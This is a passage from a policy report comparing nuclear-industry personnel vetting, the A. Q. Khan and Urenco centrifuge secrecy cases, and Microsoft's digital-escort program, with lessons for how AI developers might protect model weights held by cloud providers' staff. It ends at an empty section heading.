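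Over about 35 years of testing in the nuclear industry, contractors' workers tested positive for drugs or alcohol at two to three times the rate of licensees' own employees, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026). Because these are rates, they allow a per-person comparison of contractors and employees, which the insider crime cases collected by CERT did not. They are only weak evidence about theft or sabotage, because most people who fail a drug test have no such plans.

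### Checks that continue after admission

Workers inside the plant must watch one another and report worrying behavior. Before getting access, each worker takes a course in recognizing behavior that could threaten the plant and passes an exam, and then takes a refresher every year. When a worker is reported, the reviewing official reassesses that person's access. If the official has reason to doubt the person's reliability, he must suspend or end that access while he investigates.

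Workers must also report their own arrests, charges and court appearances, apart from minor matters such as parking tickets. The reviewing official must reconsider a worker's access on the day the report arrives. A supervisor reviews each worker every year, and the plant repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years. For the critical jobs, the plant repeats those checks every three years and the psychological assessment every five.

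A manager must approve the list of people allowed into each vital area at least every 31 days, and the list can include only those who still need to go there for their work. Under such a rule, few technicians would keep access to a room for years after they stopped needing it. In the CERT cases, business partners used forgotten accounts, which suggests that many companies had no similar rule.

### Contractors that run the vetting

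A plant may accept all or part of an access program that a contractor or vendor runs, and many plants hire specialist firms to do background investigations. But only the plant's licensee can grant unescorted access, and it remains responsible if the contractor's checks are poor.

The licensee therefore has to audit the contractor, about every 12 months if the contractor's staff do the vetting off site or without daily supervision. The same applies to subcontractors. The licensee audits its whole program about every 24 months. Its contracts must allow it to inspect contractors and subcontractors at any time, without notice, and to take away copies of documents. Plants can share these audits, so a screening firm with ten customers may not have to undergo ten audits.

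A nuclear licensee makes a decision about each individual. This goes further than RAND's advice on AI suppliers, which lets the supplier decide whom to vet. At a nuclear plant, the nephew who posted trade secrets online in one of the CERT cases would have needed his own authorization or an escort.

Licensees and contractors also share records about workers. If a licensee or contractor learns something that casts doubt on a worker's reliability, it must tell the reviewing official of every plant where he has access that same day. In another CERT case, a fired contractor disabled a server at a government agency that had no such protection.

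A worker denied access at one plant may not enter another plant's protected area, even with an escort, until he has gone through the full initial process again. Because an error could keep him out of work across the entire industry, the rules let him see and correct the information about him. If a plant suspends his access only because paperwork is late, it cannot report the suspension as a denial, and it must remove the link between him and the suspension once he passes the check.

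The shared records may be incomplete. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that monitors the nuclear industry, told the Associated Press in 2010 that the information companies exchanged sometimes had gaps. In that year's audit, the inspector general also called for improvements concerning access to the Personnel Access Data System, the industry's shared database, but the public version omits the details.

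### A welder moves to another plant

How much a plant has to check depends on how long the worker has been away. These are the requirements for someone whose last access ended on good terms:

| Time since last access ended | What the next plant must do |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 30 days | Obtain consent, take an updated personal history and verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Update the background information; it can finish the employment check after the worker starts |
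| More than a year but less than three years | Investigate the whole gap, including every employer in the past year, and repeat the psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Carry out the full initial process |

Suppose a welder finishes an outage in New Jersey in mid-April and applies to work at a plant in Pennsylvania in mid-September, about 150 days later. The second plant asks for his consent, confirms his identity and has him disclose anything relevant since April. It can rely on what the first plant and its contractors collected for much of the other information it needs. He doesn't need another psychological assessment, but his training in observing coworkers must be up to date.

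The plant can then let him in and check his summer jobs afterwards. It has five business days to finish the check, and another five if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing disqualifying from the past five years. If the check is still incomplete by then, the plant must withdraw his access.

Ten business days is two weeks, as long as Mobley spent at Three Mile Island or Calvert Cliffs. On a job that short, a worker could leave before anyone had confirmed what he did over the summer. The check also covers only the employer he worked for longest in a month, so a job that lasted a few days may go unchecked. This concession to the outage schedule is modest, but it affects the part of the worker's history that no plant has yet examined.

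### Escorts and government vetting

Someone who hasn't been through this process can usually enter with an escort. Escorting suits a short visit, but it protects the plant only if the escort can recognize a harmful act. A guard may notice a visitor opening the wrong door but be unable to tell whether he has done a weld properly. Microsoft has used a remote version of escorting for engineers who work on government cloud systems.

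In 2019 the NRC allowed the company building two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia to escort construction workers instead of putting them through a drug and alcohol program. In June 2026 the NRC proposed to give other construction sites the same choice. The escorts would still have to be in such a program.

Governments can also vet contractors' employees. At the US Department of Energy's nuclear weapons laboratories, contractors employ most of the staff, but the department decides who gets a security clearance. The NRC grants its own authorization for certain jobs at facilities with special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium. Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the licensee must identify every job in which someone could steal the material or commit dangerous sabotage, whether alone, with an unauthorized helper, or by ordering or coercing somebody else. An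 AI company could assess each job at a data center that holds its weights in the same way, which would include the executive in Habryka's scenario, who never touches a server.

Belgium also leaves the screening to the state. In *For the first time at work at the Doel Nuclear Power Plant?*, the energy company Engie tells contractors at Doel that the government must screen each of their employees. The contractor's security officer sends the request to the nuclear regulator or the National Security Authority.

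### Sharif Mobley and Ilyass Boughalab

Mobley was a US citizen who hauled materials and put up scaffolding for contractors, mostly during outages. Officials said he had passed the criminal background check, drug tests, psychological assessment and identity check. He moved to Yemen in about 2008, where the authorities arrested him in March 2010 along with ten other al-Qaeda suspects. Yemeni officials said he then shot a guard dead while trying to escape from a hospital. The Associated Press reported at the time that nobody had linked him to any wrongdoing at the plants.

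An official of his union said he had "vital access" that let him into any area of the New Jersey plants where he worked, though guards stood at the most sensitive places. The NRC Office of the Inspector General said he could not use the plants' computer systems or see protected security information.

When the news broke, officials said that nothing he did at work had aroused suspicion. An industry investigation then found that he had told coworkers, "We are brothers in the union but if a Holy War comes, look out." He had called non-Muslims infidels, and people had seen unusual websites on his personal computer, including one with a picture of a mushroom cloud. An employee who had known him since 2002 knew about this but had not raised it before the investigation.

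A coworker's silence would be understandable. Mobley had also said that Islam was the only true faith, which is an ordinary religious belief and no reason to report anyone. The remark about a holy war gave more reason to report him, but a coworker might have taken it as a joke. The training did not help much either. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the observation program was essentially meant to help workers recognize substance abuse. The auditors listed the behaviors it covered, and the published part of that list includes yawning, shaky hands, temper outbursts and being overly suspicious of others.

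It is unclear when Mobley became dangerous. NRC managers, relying on discussions with the plants, said there was no evidence that he had been radicalized before his last job at Salem and Hope Creek. However, the plants had not known about his remarks while he worked there, which weakens the managers' view. Electricity Forum's *Beef up nuclear employee screening* puts his alleged radicalization in 2006 and notes that he passed federal background checks as late as 2008. If the 2006 date is right, at least one check missed his radicalization.

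The inspector general recommended improving the observation training, access to the shared database and the NRC's own screening procedures. The recommendation on training is blacked out in the public version. NRC managers generally agreed with the findings, and the agency had already made some changes and begun reviewing how it worked with the FBI's terrorist screening center. By 2026 the NRC listed continued reports to that center as one of the protections that would remain if it relaxed other rules.

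The Belgian case involved a more skilled worker, Ilyass Boughalab, who inspected welds at the Doel 4 reactor for the contractor AIB-Vinçotte from 2009 to 2012. His work gave him access to secure areas and the reactor, according to The Brussels Times' *Sharia4Belgium one of the accused worked on the Doel nuclear site*. He left for Syria in November 2012. The Brussels Times' *Belgian jihadist former worker at Doel nuclear plant dies in Syria* reports that he died in March 2014 and that the news emerged during the Antwerp trial in which he was a defendant. NDTV's *Brussels attacks stoke fears about security of Belgian nuclear facilities* reports that he was convicted in his absence of belonging to the extremist group Sharia4Belgium.

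Boughalab's family said that he was radicalized after he received his clearance. If so, the original screening could not have detected it. More frequent checks might have helped, but the American rules allow five years between criminal record checks for ordinary workers, and Boughalab was at Doel for only three. Any warning would have had to come from his coworkers, his employer or the police.

In 2014, after Boughalab had left, someone else at Doel opened a valve and drained the lubricant from a turbine, which burned out. According to NDTV, the plant was never in danger but had to shut down for four months. An outsider would have had trouble reaching the valve, so the person who opened it probably had authorized access. Neither Boughalab nor Mobley is known to have damaged a plant.

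### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including its reactor security rules, to reduce unnecessary burdens. The core requirements of 73.56 were still in force in July 2026, but the NRC had changed how it inspects plants and had proposed relaxing several of the vetting rules.

On April 3, 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a new inspection program that it expects to use about half the previous resources. The NRC is retiring eight of its 11 security inspection procedures, including the separate ones for access authorization and fitness for duty, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Two broader procedures will cover the parts that the NRC considers most important for risk. Licensees' duties stay the same, but inspectors may spend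 less time checking whether licensees perform them.

The NRC also created less strict access rules for some reactors licensed under regulations it published in March 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*, these plants do not have to give workers psychological assessments or the full course in observing coworkers. In June the NRC proposed extending these rules to other reactors whose owners can show that saboteurs could not cause serious harm, even with no guards or operators to stop them.

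The June proposal would also change the rules for ordinary plants:

| Requirement | Rule in force | Proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Audit of vetting by contractors | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
| Audit of the licensee's own program | Every 24 months | Every 36 months |
| Repeat credit check | Every five years, or three for critical jobs | None |
| Repeat criminal check | Every five years, or three for critical jobs | Less often for plants that join a government notification service |
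| Supervisor's annual review | All workers | Only workers whom the supervisor doesn't see often enough to judge |
| Random drug and alcohol testing | 50 percent a year | 25 percent for most licensee employees |
| Keeping vetting records | Five years after access ends | Three years |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimates that the whole proposal, most of which does not concern vetting, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists says in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the clear objective is to save owners money, and warns that plants would become more vulnerable to attack. The NRC's chairman, Ho K. Nieh, argued in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies,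 and that the new ones would not compromise security.

The case for the notification service is good. Under the FBI's version, called Rap Back, the bureau alerts a subscriber when someone whose fingerprints it has checked appears in a new criminal record. A plant could learn of an arrest promptly instead of up to five years later, without relying on the worker to report it. The service probably wouldn't have stopped Mobley, who kept passing his criminal checks.

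Longer gaps between audits are harder to defend for contractors than for the licensee's own program, because contractors work outside the licensee's routine and the licensee can't observe them as easily. The NRC gives this as its reason for auditing contractors more often, but under the proposal a screening firm could still do poor work for nearly two years before the next required audit.

The NRC also found that repeat credit checks add little. That may be true for sabotage, but debt could matter more where insiders can sell what they steal. In the CERT cases, the insiders at outsourcing firms mostly committed fraud for money. An AI company would therefore have a better reason than a nuclear plant to recheck the finances of people with access to its weights.

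In July the NRC extended the public comment period on its security rule (*Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements*, 2026). FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* quotes the agency calling a different rule its first major change to reactor regulations under the 2025 order. The security rule was therefore probably still a proposal when the NRC finalized that one.

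### What an AI company could ask of a cloud provider's staff

Federal law gives nuclear licensees access to FBI records. Section 149 of the Atomic Energy Act provides for fingerprinting and criminal-history checks, and *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* (10 CFR 73.57) applies them to nuclear plants. The licensee takes the fingerprints and sends them to the NRC, which forwards them to the FBI and returns the results. No similar law appears to give AI developers access to the FBI records of a cloud provider's technicians.

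An AI company could negotiate and pay for a contract under which only vetted people work on machines that hold its weights, with the cloud provider carrying out the checks as their employer. Commercial screening firms can search court records, but a US employer needs the worker's written permission to buy such a report. Psychological assessments would be harder to copy, because disability law restricts medical examinations by employers and tests for mental disorders usually count as medical. In the European Union, a company generally needs specific legal authority to handle criminal records. Providers offer Claude in many countries, so a single set of checks may not be lawful in all of them.

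AI developers also have less bargaining power over cloud providers than nuclear plants have over contractors. A contractor that won't accept the NRC's conditions cannot send its people into any American reactor unescorted. Amazon, Google and Microsoft face no such pressure, and few other companies have enough computing power to replace them. AI developers would have more influence if they all asked for the same terms. They could also share audits, as nuclear licensees do, so that a provider would not have to open its buildings to each customer separately. A shared list of rejected workers would be riskier, because it would amount to a private blacklist unless workers had the notice and review that the nuclear rules guarantee.

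The main public effort to design stronger vetting for AI is part of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It aims to give American AI companies the option of reaching RAND's highest security level within about three years. Its co-leader, Thiergart (2025), argued in *Security* that US government clearances are too slow for AI companies and that too many of their technical staff are foreign citizens for an all-American workforce to be realistic. She also thought the strict compartments typical of American insider programs would reduce productivity too much. She proposed adapting government processes where possible and inventing new ones where necessary. Her examples were mainly the companies' own engineers, but data-center technicians would face the same delays.

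Nuclear access authorization partly answers Thiergart's first two objections. A private company makes the decision, foreign nationals are eligible, and a welder with a recent access record can start work before the last check is complete. The system already covers workers who change employers and sites several times a year. Thiergart wanted new standards that anyone who wishes to help the United States could meet, and nuclear access authorization is closer to that than a military clearance is.

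But the nuclear rules assume weaker attackers than SL5 does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its design basis threat focuses on non-state actors, whereas RAND's two highest levels are meant to stop governments. A technician recruited by a foreign intelligence service might have steady work, good references and no criminal record, and could pass every check in 73.56. Copying weights may also be harder to notice than sabotage, because the server can keep running normally. The best-known nuclear theft of information, A. Q. Khan's removal of centrifuge designs, took place at a subcontractor rather than a power plant.

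In a data center, RAND's SL5 rule against working alone would require a second person to watch any technician who opens a server. The second person would have to know the hardware well enough to tell a repair from a theft.

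## Urenco: centrifuge secrets lost through a subcontractor, then withheld from partners

Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company, has faced two versions of the problem AI developers have with cloud providers. In the 1970s it lost secret centrifuge designs through a subcontractor's employee. Thirty years later it agreed to equip a competitor's plant with its centrifuges without sharing their design.

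Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that reactors use as fuel, and a power reactor needs 3 to 6 percent. A gas centrifuge raises the share by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the heavier and lighter forms separate. The same kind of machine can make material for a bomb, so governments classify its design. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands pooled their centrifuge work under the Treaty of Almelo in 1970 and founded Urenco the next year. Its main Dutch plant is in Almelo.

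### Khan's access through FDO

In May 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had trained in Germany, joined FDO, an engineering consultancy in Amsterdam. FDO was part of an important contractor to Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), Urenco's Dutch partner, according to an extract from David Albright's book about the Khan network, posted by its publisher, Simon & Schuster. Khan stayed at FDO until December 1975.

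Khan did not have full clearance, but this made little difference at Almelo. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed site where workers without full clearance routinely passed through the centrifuge building, which had a snack shop inside. Staff did not find it unusual to see Khan there with a notebook. Expatica, citing the website GlobalSecurity.org, reports that he had an office at Almelo by late 1974.

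In the autumn of 1974, Khan spent about two weeks at Almelo helping to translate German reports on a newer centrifuge. Histories of the case usually attribute this to his knowledge of German. A translator has to read the whole document, whatever his clearance allows, and Khan had been cleared for a different job, metallurgical work in Amsterdam.

Khan was able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, according to a secret report that several ministries commissioned in July 1979. The Dutch investigative program Argos obtained the report and describes its findings in *Rol Nederland bij ontwikkeling atoombom Midden Oosten* and a longer text on the same broadcast. FDO had developed manufacturing techniques for Urenco's machines, probably including the 4M, the most modern centrifuge in 1979, and Khan could have seen the drawings. Previously, people had generally assumed that he took outdated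 designs from Almelo.

### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technician at FDO, came to suspect his colleague Khan. He later said he had seen secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and he had letters to support his allegations. In *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016), an article by the SP, a Dutch political party, Veerman recalls that people called him crazy and told him to burn the letters and keep quiet. He refused. The authorities arrested him and questioned him for three days in an Amsterdam prison, while Khan remained free.

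This is largely Veerman's account, but some of the official papers are consistent with it. *WOB*, by the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel, lists the documents that the Dutch government has released about the case. They include letters from Khan to one or more former colleagues, a letter of recommendation that FDO wrote for him, and a summary of FDO's deals with Pakistan. FDO was poorly placed to judge a complaint about Khan because it had recommended him and did business with his country.

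It is hard to identify anyone else whose job was to act on the warning, because FDO employed Khan, UCN ran the Dutch centrifuge work, and three governments shared responsibility for the secrets. A technician at a cloud provider who suspects a colleague would need a way to report this to the AI developer, because his own employer might not want to hear about it.

The Dutch authorities may also have had reasons to leave Khan alone. Another Stop Wapenhandel article cites a New York Times claim that the CIA twice kept them from arresting him so that it could watch Pakistan's nuclear program. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, had given Argos a similar explanation in 2005. If he was right, the warnings reached people who could act on them, but those people put learning about Pakistan's program ahead of protecting Urenco's designs. An AI company that reports a suspected spy to its government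 could face the same conflict of interest.

### What Khan took to Pakistan

Khan left the Netherlands with secret Urenco blueprints in early 1976, according to Expatica. He then led Pakistan's centrifuge project and later ran a network that sold nuclear know-how to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Argos reported that the centrifuges found in Libya and Iran derived from the more advanced Dutch technology he could access.

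Pakistan had the blueprints but still needed the parts. One supplier, Van Doorne Transmissie, sent it about 6,200 steel tubes for centrifuge casings in 1976 without an export license, according to a Dutch law student's article summarized in a US embassy cable in the National Security Archive. Khan also relied on his university friend Henk Slebos and on the profit motive of perhaps a thousand companies, according to the Transnational Institute's *Project Butter Factory*.

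Those purchases gave governments further chances to notice the theft and slow it down. Someone who steals model weights needs computers to run them, but he can rent those or may already own them. He does not need to order thousands of unusual parts.

### The inquiry and the prosecution

The case became widely known in 1979, when the German television channel ZDF reported on it. Urenco's other two governments were unhappy. That June, the committee through which the three governments supervised the company agreed to review its security (Hansard, the British parliamentary record, 1979). In October, a British minister told parliament that the Dutch had not provided their investigation report by the committee's last meeting (Hansard, 1979). Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised the matter with her Dutch counterpart in December.

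On February 29, 1980, the Dutch government sent parliament an edited version of the findings of an interdepartmental group known as the Bos working group. The original report became public only on December 22, 2005, according to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*. The edited version left out the 4M. In it, the group said it could not establish beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed it to a foreign power. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* quotes this passage and accuses the government of playing the affair down.

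The omission is hard to defend, but the two findings don't contradict each other. The secret report of July 1979 covered what Khan could have seen, and the public one covered what investigators could prove he did. Where people wander in informally and take notes by hand, investigators are bound to prove much less than someone could have seen. Kernenergie in Nederland says the July investigators found that Khan had obtained parts of the 4M technology, but the passage Argos quotes supports only the weaker claim that he probably had access to it.

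In February 1981 Dutch prosecutors announced a criminal investigation of Khan. They did not seek his arrest, because they could not have him extradited. They also opened preliminary investigations of FDO and Van Doorne. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but the conviction was overturned because the authorities had not properly served him with the court papers. By 2005 the criminal file was missing from the Amsterdam courts, and the national archive inspectorate wrote a report on its disappearance.

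### Written rules for people who handle the secrets

The four governments behind Urenco's later partnership with France set out detailed rules for access in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in 2005 and in force since July 2006. The British text is the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (2007). Several of its rules address weaknesses that Khan exploited:

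| The Khan case | The rule under the Treaty of Cardiff |
| --- | --- |
| A new task took Khan beyond the job for which he had clearance | A person needs clearance at the level of the information and a "need to know" it |
| People without full clearance walked through the centrifuge building | A visitor's own government must vouch for him in writing beforehand, and the host learns which subjects he may discuss |
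| Khan was a Pakistani citizen | Citizens of other countries get no access to information graded confidential or above unless the governments' joint committee agrees |
| British politicians complained that the Dutch had not told them of the breach | The country concerned must promptly tell the others about any loss or reasonable suspicion of one |
| Secret blueprints left the country | Staff register and handle secret documents separately, and count them every year |

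An annual count can reveal that a blueprint is missing, but not that someone has copied a dimension from it into a notebook. Such notes are also classified under the treaty, which covers information "in any form", but nobody can take inventory of notes they don't know about, so preventing that loss depends on controlling who can enter rooms where the information is visible.

Urenco's governments probably already had similar rules when Khan was walking around with his notebook. Jacques Remiller, a member of the French National Assembly who reported on the treaty before France approved it, explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères* (2005) that the drafters reproduced the structure and terms of the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, apart from some outdated clauses and some changes since then. The main failure was that people at the site did not follow the rules. A contract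 that limits a cloud provider's staff to the information they need could fail in the same way unless somebody checks who enters the building.

### The black box in France

The French nuclear company Areva needed to replace its old enrichment plant at Tricastin, which used so much electricity that it was becoming uncompetitive. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the energy, but France had never developed them. Areva bought half of the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which designs and makes centrifuges, from its direct competitor Urenco. Areva and Urenco continued to compete to sell enriched uranium.

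Areva's stake in ETC did not entitle it to the centrifuge design. The Treaty of Cardiff requires the governments to ensure that nobody gains access to classified information by owning shares in ETC, directly or indirectly. Senior Urenco officials told the trade journal NuclearFuel in December 2005 that Areva would not see individual components or design information. In an article reposted by the French antinuclear group Sortir du nucléaire, the journal called the plant a "black box", a term that does not appear in the treaty.

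French senator Xavier Pintat described the commercial terms in a report for the Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* (Pintat, 2005). Areva received a license to use the technology, but ETC remained the technology's sole owner. ETC would make the centrifuges in Germany and the Netherlands and have them assembled at Tricastin. The centrifuges would account for more than half of the plant's cost of about 3 billion euros, and Areva would also pay a royalty based on their capacity.

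However, Pintat also wrote that ETC would provide all the information and know-how Areva needed to design, build and run the plant. An operator has to know how a machine behaves even if it doesn't know what is inside, and some of that behavior presumably gives clues to the design. According to Carnegie Endowment (2013), ETC still owned and controlled the classified know-how for designing, developing and manufacturing centrifuge plants.

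### The American plant

In the United States, Urenco's technology is less of a secret from the customer because the customer is Urenco's own subsidiary, which runs an enrichment plant at Eunice, New Mexico. The NRC licensed the plant in 2006, and the license runs until June 2040, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES)*. Because the plant is foreign-owned, US ownership rules also apply to it. The technology must still be kept secret from unauthorized people in the United States and from any other country.

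The legal basis is the Washington Agreement, which the three Urenco governments signed with the United States in 1992 (Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden, de Bondsrepubliek Duitsland* (1992)). It lets the American venture receive centrifuge technology to build and run the plant, but only for peaceful purposes, and nobody may pass the technology on to a country outside the agreement. In 2011, the four Cardiff governments and the United States signed a further agreement that covers any additional American plants using ETC's centrifuges but does not apply to Eunice (Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst tussen de Regering van de Verenigde Staten van Amerika* (2011)).

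The Washington Agreement and the Treaty of Cardiff both treat the information built into centrifuges as classified. Opening a machine gives access to that information, so it requires the same authorization as reading the drawings. Neither treaty names the people who may open, repair or dismantle a centrifuge, and both presumably leave the division of that work to contracts between ETC and the plants. In France, ETC also sells services for building and operating the plant, which would let its own staff do the most sensitive jobs.

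Centrifuges remain protected after they fail or are decommissioned. The Washington Agreement lists information in failed centrifuges among the classified data that a plant might produce. Its main protections continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the equipment is under American control or until all four governments agree that it is no longer useful for relevant nuclear work.

The host governments learn more than a customer does. France's national agency handles clearances for French citizens on the project, supervises classified contracts and investigates suspected leaks. In the United States, classified information from Europe goes first to the NRC, which must protect it at least as strictly as the governments that sent it. An earlier agreement, published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1990), allowed Urenco to share the secrets that American authorities needed to license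 a plant.

International inspectors also have access, for a narrower purpose. Any French plant that uses ETC's centrifuges must be under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material does not go to weapons. The United States agreed to make the Eunice plant eligible for IAEA safeguards, and the four governments promised their best efforts to have them applied. The checks do not require inspectors to learn how to build a centrifuge, but Urenco acknowledges that the technology's complexity makes verification difficult.

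The Washington Agreement also restricts what the supplier may learn from the plant. A running centrifuge produces data on performance and breakdowns, and US law treats some of it as secret even from Urenco. Urenco therefore had to write a guide to the data it expected, based on its European plants. Before any data goes to Urenco, a reviewer approved by the NRC compares it with the guide and refers anything unfamiliar to the US government. The NRC also audits a random sample, normally every year.

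The negotiators admitted that the reviewer could not examine everything before Urenco staff saw it, because those staff would be on site providing technical support. A rule about documents does little to control what a person in the room can observe. Khan's notebook had exposed the same problem, though in that case the secrets at risk were Urenco's.

### Sealed centrifuges and model weights

A close equivalent to a sealed centrifuge is a set of encrypted weights that sits on another company's machines and can be unlocked only by an approved chip. The host can use the model while the developer keeps the weights secret. The sealed device that RAND proposed for SL5 would be an even closer equivalent.

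Parts of the legal arrangement would carry over well. An AI developer could license the use of a model without giving up ownership, as ETC did. It could require its partners to treat any chip or disk that has held the weights as secret until it is destroyed, even after the contract ends. It could ask them to report suspected leaks promptly, without waiting for proof. And it could separate investment from access, which matters because Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and host its models.

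The physical comparison between centrifuges and servers is weaker. A thief has to stop a centrifuge and break into it to take it apart, and the operator can notice by counting the working machines. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place and the server running. The host of a centrifuge can cut off its electricity, but this only stops production. A skilled attacker who controls a computer's building and power has unlimited time at an open machine, which is what worried Habryka. The developer may be a thousand miles away and sees only the data the machine sends.

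Copies of a model are also harder to count than centrifuges. ETC makes every centrifuge in a factory and knows where it sent each one. A cloud provider can create another copy of a model in minutes to meet demand, so the developer would need to control every release of the decryption keys to keep an equally reliable count.

Governments also back the centrifuge rules. The host country can prosecute a leak as a crime against state secrets, and it has promised other governments that it will protect the design. Weights, by contrast, are normally a company's trade secret, and most of a developer's protection against its cloud provider comes from a contract. Khan's case shows the limits of prosecution, however, because a thief who has reached a friendly country may never stand trial.

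Khan's method of copying by hand would not work on weights. A page of notes holds perhaps 3,000 characters, so a one-terabyte model would fill more than 300 million pages. The method would work well on training techniques, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to compartmentalize, because a few pages can describe a technique.

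## Microsoft's digital escorts and the limits on cloud operators' access

For nearly a decade, Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems that the US Defense Department did not allow them to access. An American with a security clearance, known as a digital escort, entered the commands for them. The news organization ProPublica disclosed the arrangement in July 2025. The systems held military data rather than model weights, but the case shows in unusual detail how a cloud provider's maintenance staff work, and how little even a very powerful customer knew about them.

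### How the escorts worked

The department classes the data involved as Impact Levels 4 and 5, the most sensitive unclassified government information. Some of it directly supports military operations. The department's cloud rules required anyone handling it to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident.

This rule was awkward for Microsoft, which had large operations in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, the program manager who dealt with federal officials, told ProPublica that the officials had raised the possibility of hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud. He considered this a nonstarter because the labor costs would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". Microsoft began using them around 2016, when it also won approval to hold highly sensitive data under FedRAMP, the federal program that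 assesses cloud companies.

A typical job began when an engineer in China filed a request to update a firewall, install a bug fix or read logs to trace a fault. An escort in the United States picked up the request and met the engineer on a conference call. The engineer briefly described the job and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the department's system with limited inspection.

Many escorts were contractors whom Microsoft found through staffing firms such as Insight Global. One Insight Global escort said the firm's team of roughly 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with China-based staff. A January 2025 Insight Global advertisement offered pay starting at $18 an hour and required a "secret" clearance, but listed specific technical skills only as preferred. Insight Global told ProPublica that it assesses candidates' technical ability and trains the people it hires.

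### What an escort could stop

Like an escort at a nuclear plant, a digital escort can stop only what he recognizes as harmful. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave the example of a script called "fix_servers.sh" that is actually malicious. The escort sees a plausible name and pastes it in. To recognize the harm, he would have to read the code and understand the service it changes, and Erickson said that only the people who work on a service have the knowledge to fix it. The Insight Global escort said the jobs varied too widely for anyone to learn enough by doing them.

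The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets federal technical standards, had already recommended that escorts for maintenance work inside government offices be cleared, authorized and "technically qualified". Microsoft's escorts were much more likely to have the clearance than the technical skills.

The escorts were still of some use. Erickson said they were mainly there to keep engineers from seeing passwords and customer data, and that each session left a recording and a witness. A recording may deter someone who expects others to check it, and it helps investigators afterwards. The Insight Global escort thought that a malicious update would "absolutely" get caught, but had no idea whether that would happen before the update did damage. Late detection may be tolerable for sabotage, because an administrator can often restore a server from a backup. It helps much less against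 the theft of weights, because nobody can take back a stolen copy.

The engineers also learned about the systems they worked on. Jeremy Daum, who studies Chinese law at Yale, said that Chinese intelligence could place an officer in one of these jobs or question people who already held them. Erickson saw no reason to suspect someone more because of his country of origin. That is fair to the individual engineer, but Daum was describing pressure that a government can put on even honest people within its reach. ProPublica did not report any attack by an escorted engineer and said it was difficult to know whether one had occurred.

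Microsoft said that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". This was true in that an escort entered every command, but the engineer wrote it, and an escort who pastes in commands without checking them adds little control over what they do. Microsoft also told Fox News that everyone with privileged access had to pass federally approved background checks.

The company's stronger argument was that it had other protections besides escorts, including automated code reviews, monitoring and an internal process called Lockbox, in which an employee in the United States reviewed each request. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, thought the remaining risk was minimal. He may be right, but Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox worked, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have caught Erickson's script.

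Crowley had made a different argument to federal officials. He asked one of them who had written the code in products from other vendors, such as IBM, and the official could not say for certain that only US citizens had. Crowley saw no reason to treat the cloud differently if the government accepted that uncertainty in ordinary software. However, a vendor can test a product before release and usually ships the same version to many customers, whereas a command entered on one customer's live system takes effect immediately and can target that customer alone.

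### What the department knew

Several people had objected to the use of digital escorts. A former Microsoft employee involved in cybersecurity strategy opposed the idea before it started, and the Insight Global escort complained to both companies over several years. In 2024 Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress. The inspector general of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's computing, interviewed him and three others, then closed the case and referred it to management. A year later, a DISA spokesperson initially could not find anyone who had heard of digital escorts. Schiller struggled to get anyone to act, much as Frits Veerman had with his suspicions about Khan, even though Schiller went directly to the Defense Department, which owned the data.

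Microsoft insisted that it had disclosed the practice. ProPublica later obtained the 125-page security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through, Microsoft explained that a screened operator would escort "non-screened personnel". It did not mention China or foreign engineers, or that the escorts could be contractors. An official could easily have assumed that the phrase referred to American employees awaiting background checks. John Sherman, the department's chief information officer under President Biden, called it a "case of not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

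The outside assessor did not prevent the misunderstanding. Under the federal process, the cloud company hires and pays its own assessor, and Microsoft used Kratos. Microsoft said it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos said its job was to determine whether a company had documented its controls accurately, and it denied that clients paid for a favorable result. An AI developer that relies on a provider's audit certificate could miss a similar arrangement, so it would need to ask who does the maintenance, which country they work in and who employs them.

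### The rules that followed

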